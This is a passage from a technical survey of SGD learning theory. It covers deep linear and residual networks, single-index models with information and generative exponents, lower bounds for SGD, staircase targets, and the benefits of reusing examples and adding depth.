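Nguegnang and colleagues draw their batches from a fixed dataset. Their boundedness proof needs only a limit on the size of the data in each batch, so the theorem seems likely to extend to a stream of bounded examples, but they do not prove this. They also leave open the case without a penalty, because they could not show that the weights stay bounded in that case.

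The more common penalty on the squared length of the weights can create bad local minima in deep linear networks, according to *Deep Linear Networks Dynamics*. An example with three weights is the loss $\tfrac12(abc-1)^2+0.05(a^2+b^2+c^2)$. Near the origin the product $abc$ is much smaller than the penalty, so the origin is a local minimum with loss 0.5, although the lowest loss is about 0.145. With two weights, the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2+0.05(a^2+b^2)$ still falls from the origin along $(1,1)$. The penalty of Nguegnang and colleagues does not cause this problem at the origin, because it is even smaller than the product there.

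### Residual networks without nonlinearities

Residual connections keep the signal from vanishing, but they do not by themselves guarantee fast training. For a linear residual network with $L$ blocks, each scaled by $1/L$, Zhang and Peyré prove exponential convergence on the condition that no block's unscaled map ever exceeds some size $B<L$. Compared with a two-layer network, the guaranteed rate is then lower by a factor of

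$$\Big(1-\frac BL\Big)^{2(L-1)},$$

which approaches $e^{-2B}$ for a large number of blocks. This is 0.14 for $B=1$ and 0.00005 for $B=5$. The bound on the blocks is an assumption, since the loss depends only on the product of all blocks and conservation within each block does not control that product.

Barboni's example from the previous section, which Peyré describes, shows what can go wrong when the blocks are as large as $L$. Its output factor $(1+z/L)^L$, which should equal 1, is a polynomial in $z$, and the distance between a nonconstant polynomial and a fixed number has no local minimum except where it is zero. Every local minimum is therefore global. With eight blocks, the eight minima lie on a circle of radius 8 around the saddle at $z=-8$. The circle grows with depth. Within half the circle's radius of the saddle, the output's magnitude is below 0.004 with 8 blocks and below $10^{-24}$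 with 80, so the loss is almost constant over a large region. A guarantee that every local minimum is global does not bound the time that gradient descent may spend in that region.

### One hidden direction

One solvable nonlinear problem is the single-index model, whose target depends on a single direction of the input. The inputs have $d$ independent standard Gaussian features, and $y=f(v\cdot x)$ plus noise, where $v$ is an unknown vector of length 1. The learner is one neuron $f(w\cdot x)$ with the correct $f$, and it rescales $w$ to length 1 after each SGD step on a fresh example. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) shows that the population risk then depends only on the overlap $m=w\cdot v$. The overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$ at a random start, which is 0.03 for $d=1{,}000$, and it is 1 when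 $w=v$.

To see how the risk depends on $m$, expand $f$ in Hermite polynomials, which are $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on. These are uncorrelated with one another when $z$ is Gaussian. If $c_j$ is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree $j$, scaled to variance 1, the population risk under squared loss is

$$R=\sum_{j\ge1}c_j^2\,(1-m^j)+\text{noise}.$$

The information exponent $k$ is the smallest $j\ge1$ with $c_j\ne0$. Near the start, $m$ is small, so the lowest power $m^k$ dominates the slope of the risk. ReLU and sigmoid targets have $k=1$, and $z^2$ and $|z|$ have $k=2$. The target $z^3$ has $k=1$ because it contains a multiple of $z$, but $z^3-3z$ has $k=3$.

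Three effects change the overlap at each step. The population gradient raises $m$ by about $\eta m^{k-1}$, ignoring constants. Sampling noise moves it randomly by about $\eta$. The gradient on one example has a squared length of order $d$, almost all of it in useless directions, so rescaling $w$ to length 1 shrinks $m$ by a fraction of about $\eta^2d$.

For $k\ge3$, the gain exceeds the shrinkage at the start only if $\eta$ is at most of order $d^{-k/2}$. At that step size the overlap needs about $1/(\eta m^{k-2})=d^{k-1}$ examples to double. Meanwhile, the random movement adds up to about $\eta\sqrt{d^{k-1}}=1/\sqrt d$, no more than the starting overlap. Later doublings take fewer examples because the slope grows faster than $m$, so the total is also of order $d^{k-1}$. For $k=2$, each doubling takes about $d$ examples, and the number of doublings is of order $\ln d$. For $k=1$, the slope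 does not depend on $m$, and order $d$ examples suffice.

| Information exponent | Example of a target | Order of examples needed | For $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | $d$ | 1,000 |
| 2 | $z^2$ | $d\ln d$ | 6,900 |
| 3 | $z^3-3z$ | $d^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | $z^4-6z^2+3$ | $d^3$ | 1,000,000,000 |

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the overlap stays near zero if the number of examples is well below these values, and that it reaches 1 with somewhat more. For $k\ge3$, the extra factor is at most $(\ln d)^2$, which is about 48 at $d=1{,}000$. Also for $k\ge3$, the first result requires steps of about the size above or smaller. With larger steps, they prove failure only below order $d^{k/2}$ examples.

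Once the overlap has reached a constant such as 0.1, the rest of training takes only order $d$ examples for every $k$. For $k\ge2$, training therefore uses nearly all its examples to reach that overlap. In experiments with 3,000 features, runs on $z^3-3z$ from a random start used up to 90 million examples, most of them before the overlap became substantial, while runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 converged rapidly within 1.5 million. A method with a fixed kernel needs on the order of $d^3$ examples for a cubic target.

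The proof replaces convexity with a weaker condition, that the population risk falls steadily as the overlap grows from 0 to 1. This condition can fail when the learner's activation doesn't match the target's. If the target is $z^2-1$ and the learner is linear, the risk does not depend on $m$ and SGD wanders forever. If the two activations have the same quadratic coefficient but degree-4 coefficients of opposite sign, the run can stall at an overlap of 0.71 for a long time. The theorem also assumes that the run starts with a positive overlap. For odd $k$, a single neuron with a negative overlap moves toward zero and may get stuck there, although in a wide network about half of the neurons start with a positive overlap.

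### Lower bounds for ordinary SGD

Training usually does not rescale the weights after each step, and most networks have more than one neuron. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that ordinary SGD needs at least order $d^{\max(k-1,1)}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad set of predictors. Their general theorem applies to networks of any depth whose input passes through a trained weight matrix.

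The idea is clearest for one neuron. The gradient on an example is $a_tx_t$, where the number $a_t$ is the derivative of the loss in the neuron's score, so after $n$ steps

$$w_n=w_0-\eta\sum_{t=1}^n a_tx_t .$$

If the $a_t$ were constants, this would be a random walk with no preferred direction, and the overlap with any fixed direction would remain about $1/\sqrt d$. But $a_t$ depends on $x_t$ and all earlier examples. Barzilai and Shamir show that the walk still behaves nearly the same way while the population gradient is weak, as long as rare, very large values of $a_t$ do not dominate. They measure this dominance with a "gradient condition number", which for one neuron is essentially the ratio of the largest $a_t^2$ to its mean.

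This removes a gap in earlier lower bounds. Many of those bounds model SGD as a statistical query method, which receives averages with worst-case errors, but the noise in SGD comes from sampling and is not adversarial. Barzilai and Shamir list problems, such as finding a planted direction in a noisy tensor, for which the worst-case model is too pessimistic. With their own method, they prove that SGD on two-layer networks cannot learn certain periodic functions of a hidden direction, a continuous counterpart of parities, from polynomially many examples in $d$.

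### Squared labels

Plain SGD needs $d^{k-1}$ examples, while roughly $d$ determine the $d$ unknown entries of $v$. Methods that learn about the target only through averages of the label multiplied by a function of the input face a barrier between these two counts, at $d^{k/2}$. The squared loss leads to such averages because its gradient in the weights is $(f(w\cdot x)-y)\,\nabla f(w\cdot x)$, where the label appears only in the product $y\,\nabla f(w\cdot x)$.

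When $f$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$, targets with two random directions have a correlation of about $d^{-k/2}$, because the directions have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$. There are far more than polynomially many of these nearly uncorrelated targets, and a function of the input can have a correlation much larger than $d^{-k/4}$ with only a few of them. An average that is accurate only to $d^{-k/4}$ therefore rules out very few targets. Greater accuracy requires more than $d^{k/2}$ examples, since the error of an average over $n$ examples is about $1/\sqrt n$. For $k=3$ and $d=1{,}000$, this barrier is about 32,000 examples. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) report in *From Information to Generative Exponent* that online SGD on a smoothed loss, a method from 2023, attains it.

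A nonlinear function of the label can carry a much stronger signal than the label. If $y=z^3-3z$ with $z=v\cdot x$, the average of $y$ times any quadratic function of the input is zero. But $|y|$ tends to be large when $|z|$ is large, so inputs with large $|y|$ are more spread out along $v$. The average of $y^2((u\cdot x)^2-1)$ is 36 when $u=v$ and zero when $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $v$, so the square of the label has information exponent 2. The generative exponent $k_*$ is the smallest information exponent that any function of the label can have.

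SGD gains access to $y^2$ if it takes two steps in a row on the same example. When the output is small, the first step, of size $\eta_1$, changes the score on that example by about $\eta_1d\,y\,f'(w\cdot x)$, since $\|x\|^2\approx d$. The second gradient then contains

$$y\,f'(w\cdot x)\,x+\eta_1d\;y^2f'(w\cdot x)\,f''(w\cdot x)\,x+\dots$$

The second term contains the signal from $y^2$. In general, SGD that uses each example twice in this way can learn the direction from about $d^{\max(k_*-1,1)}$ examples, which is nearly linear in $d$ for every polynomial target. For $z^3-3z$ and $d=1{,}000$, it needs thousands of examples instead of a million, ignoring constants. The algorithm needs no extra storage because it discards each example after the second step.

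The first step must be large enough for this to work, because in this example the second term matters only if $\eta_1$ exceeds order $d^{-3/2}$. Above that size, the balance of gain and shrinkage used earlier implies that training needs about $1/(\eta_1^2d)$ examples, which falls from $d^2$ at $\eta_1=d^{-3/2}$ to $d$ at $\eta_1=1/d$. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\eta_1=0.0001$, it needs about 100,000 examples. Tsiolis and colleagues prove such transitions for a broad class of algorithms. Their result also helps to explain why the best proven guarantees for training with infinitely small steps on stored data still depend on the information exponent, even though that method reuses every example all the time. As the step shrinks to zero, the term with $y^2$ disappears.

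Changing the loss can also bring in nonlinear functions of the label. For instance, the derivative of $\tfrac14(f-y)^4$ with respect to the output $f$ contains the terms $3fy^2$ and $-y^3$, so even a single step on a fresh example uses them. None of these methods helps if the label takes only two values, because every function of such a label is a constant plus a multiple of the label. For example, if the label is the product of three random signs, its square is always 1.

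### Several directions and staircases

A multi-index target depends on a few directions instead of one. One example is the product of the signs of $p$ perpendicular scores, $\prod_i\mathrm{sign}(u_i\cdot x)$, which has information exponent $p$. For this target, Barzilai and Shamir's bound is of order $d^{p-1}$ when $p\ge2$. They measure progress by the largest overlap between any combination of the first layer's weight vectors and any combination of the hidden directions. This measure is informative only when the first layer is much narrower than $d$, because combinations of $d$ independent weight vectors include every direction from the start.

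When the target depends on several directions, the order in which the network finds them matters. If each input consists of $d$ random signs, the target $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ is much easier to learn than $x_1x_2x_3$, even though it has more terms. For a neuron $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ with small weights of order $1/\sqrt d$, the part of the gradient with respect to $w_i$ that contains the label is the average of $y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_i$.

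- For $x_1x_2x_3$, this average for $i=1$ is proportional to $w_2w_3$, which is about $1/d$. The neuron has to find all three coordinates at once, and by the same estimate as for $k=3$ this takes about $d^2$ examples.
- For the sum, the term $x_1$ gives a signal of constant size, so $w_1$ grows within about $d$ examples. Once $w_1$ is large, the term $x_1x_2$ gives $w_2$ a constant signal, because the neuron's slope now depends on $x_1$. When both are large, $x_1x_2x_3$ does the same for $w_3$ with a suitable activation.

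A target built this way is called a staircase. The leap of a target is the largest number of new coordinates that the network must find at once when the terms are learned in the most favourable order. It is 1 for the staircase, 2 for $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ and 3 for $x_1x_2x_3$ alone. The estimate for one direction suggests that learning a target of leap $\ell$ takes about $d^{\max(\ell-1,1)}$ examples, up to logarithms. With $d=1{,}000$, that is thousands for the first two targets and a million for the third. The loss plateaus before the network finds new coordinates, as in a deep linear network. Tsiolis and colleagues credit Abbe and colleagues with analysing these dynamics in 2023 and proving matching lower bounds for methods that use only averages of the label times a function of the input. Tsiolis and colleagues add that general multi-index targets remain hard to analyse, and that several recent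 papers instead study sums of functions that each depend on one direction.

Reusing examples helps here too. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using the same batch twice is enough to learn something about a much larger class of targets than staircases. In some cases, this does better than a single pass over more examples.

### What additional layers contribute

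Depth does not make a hidden direction easier for plain SGD to find. Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound treats everything after the first layer as a function of $w\cdot x$, which may change during training. If the gradients are well behaved, the bound limits how quickly the first layer can align with the target, whatever that function is.

Extra layers can still change which functions of the label enter the updates. Tsiolis and colleagues analyse a two-layer network that, for each example, first updates the output weights and then the hidden weights. The change in the output weights is proportional to $y$, and the gradient for the hidden weights multiplies it by $y$ again, so the update contains $y^2$ although each weight changes only once per example. If $f^2$ has information exponent 1 or 2 and the output-weight step is large enough, the method needs only slightly more than $d$ examples.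 They extend it to a sparsely connected network with $D$ layers, where the condition applies to $f^D$ instead. This benefit of depth requires further assumptions on the target and the activations, and a specially designed training procedure.

Targets with several stages offer a different benefit. For example, let $q(x)=x^{\mathsf T}Ax$ be a quadratic function that involves all $d$ directions about equally, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $y=g(q(x))$ for a cubic $g$ that increases on average. The average of $y\,x_ix_j$ with $i\ne j$ is approximately proportional to $A_{ij}$, and the averages of $y(x_i^2-1)$ similarly give the diagonal. About $d^2$ examples are therefore enough to estimate $q$, which leaves only the one-input function $g$ to fit. With $d=100$, this takes on the order of 10,000 examples. A method with a fixed kernel would need about $d^6$, or $10^{12}$, because the target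 is a polynomial of degree 6 in the input.

A three-layer network can carry out this procedure. Its first hidden layer supplies quadratic functions of the input, the second combines them into $q$, and the output weights and biases fit $g$. A two-layer network has no second hidden layer in which to represent $q$, and because $q$ involves all input directions, its neurons have no small set of directions to find. In this calculation the layers are trained one after another and the first is kept fixed, so it does not show that one-pass SGD on all three layers together would find $q$.
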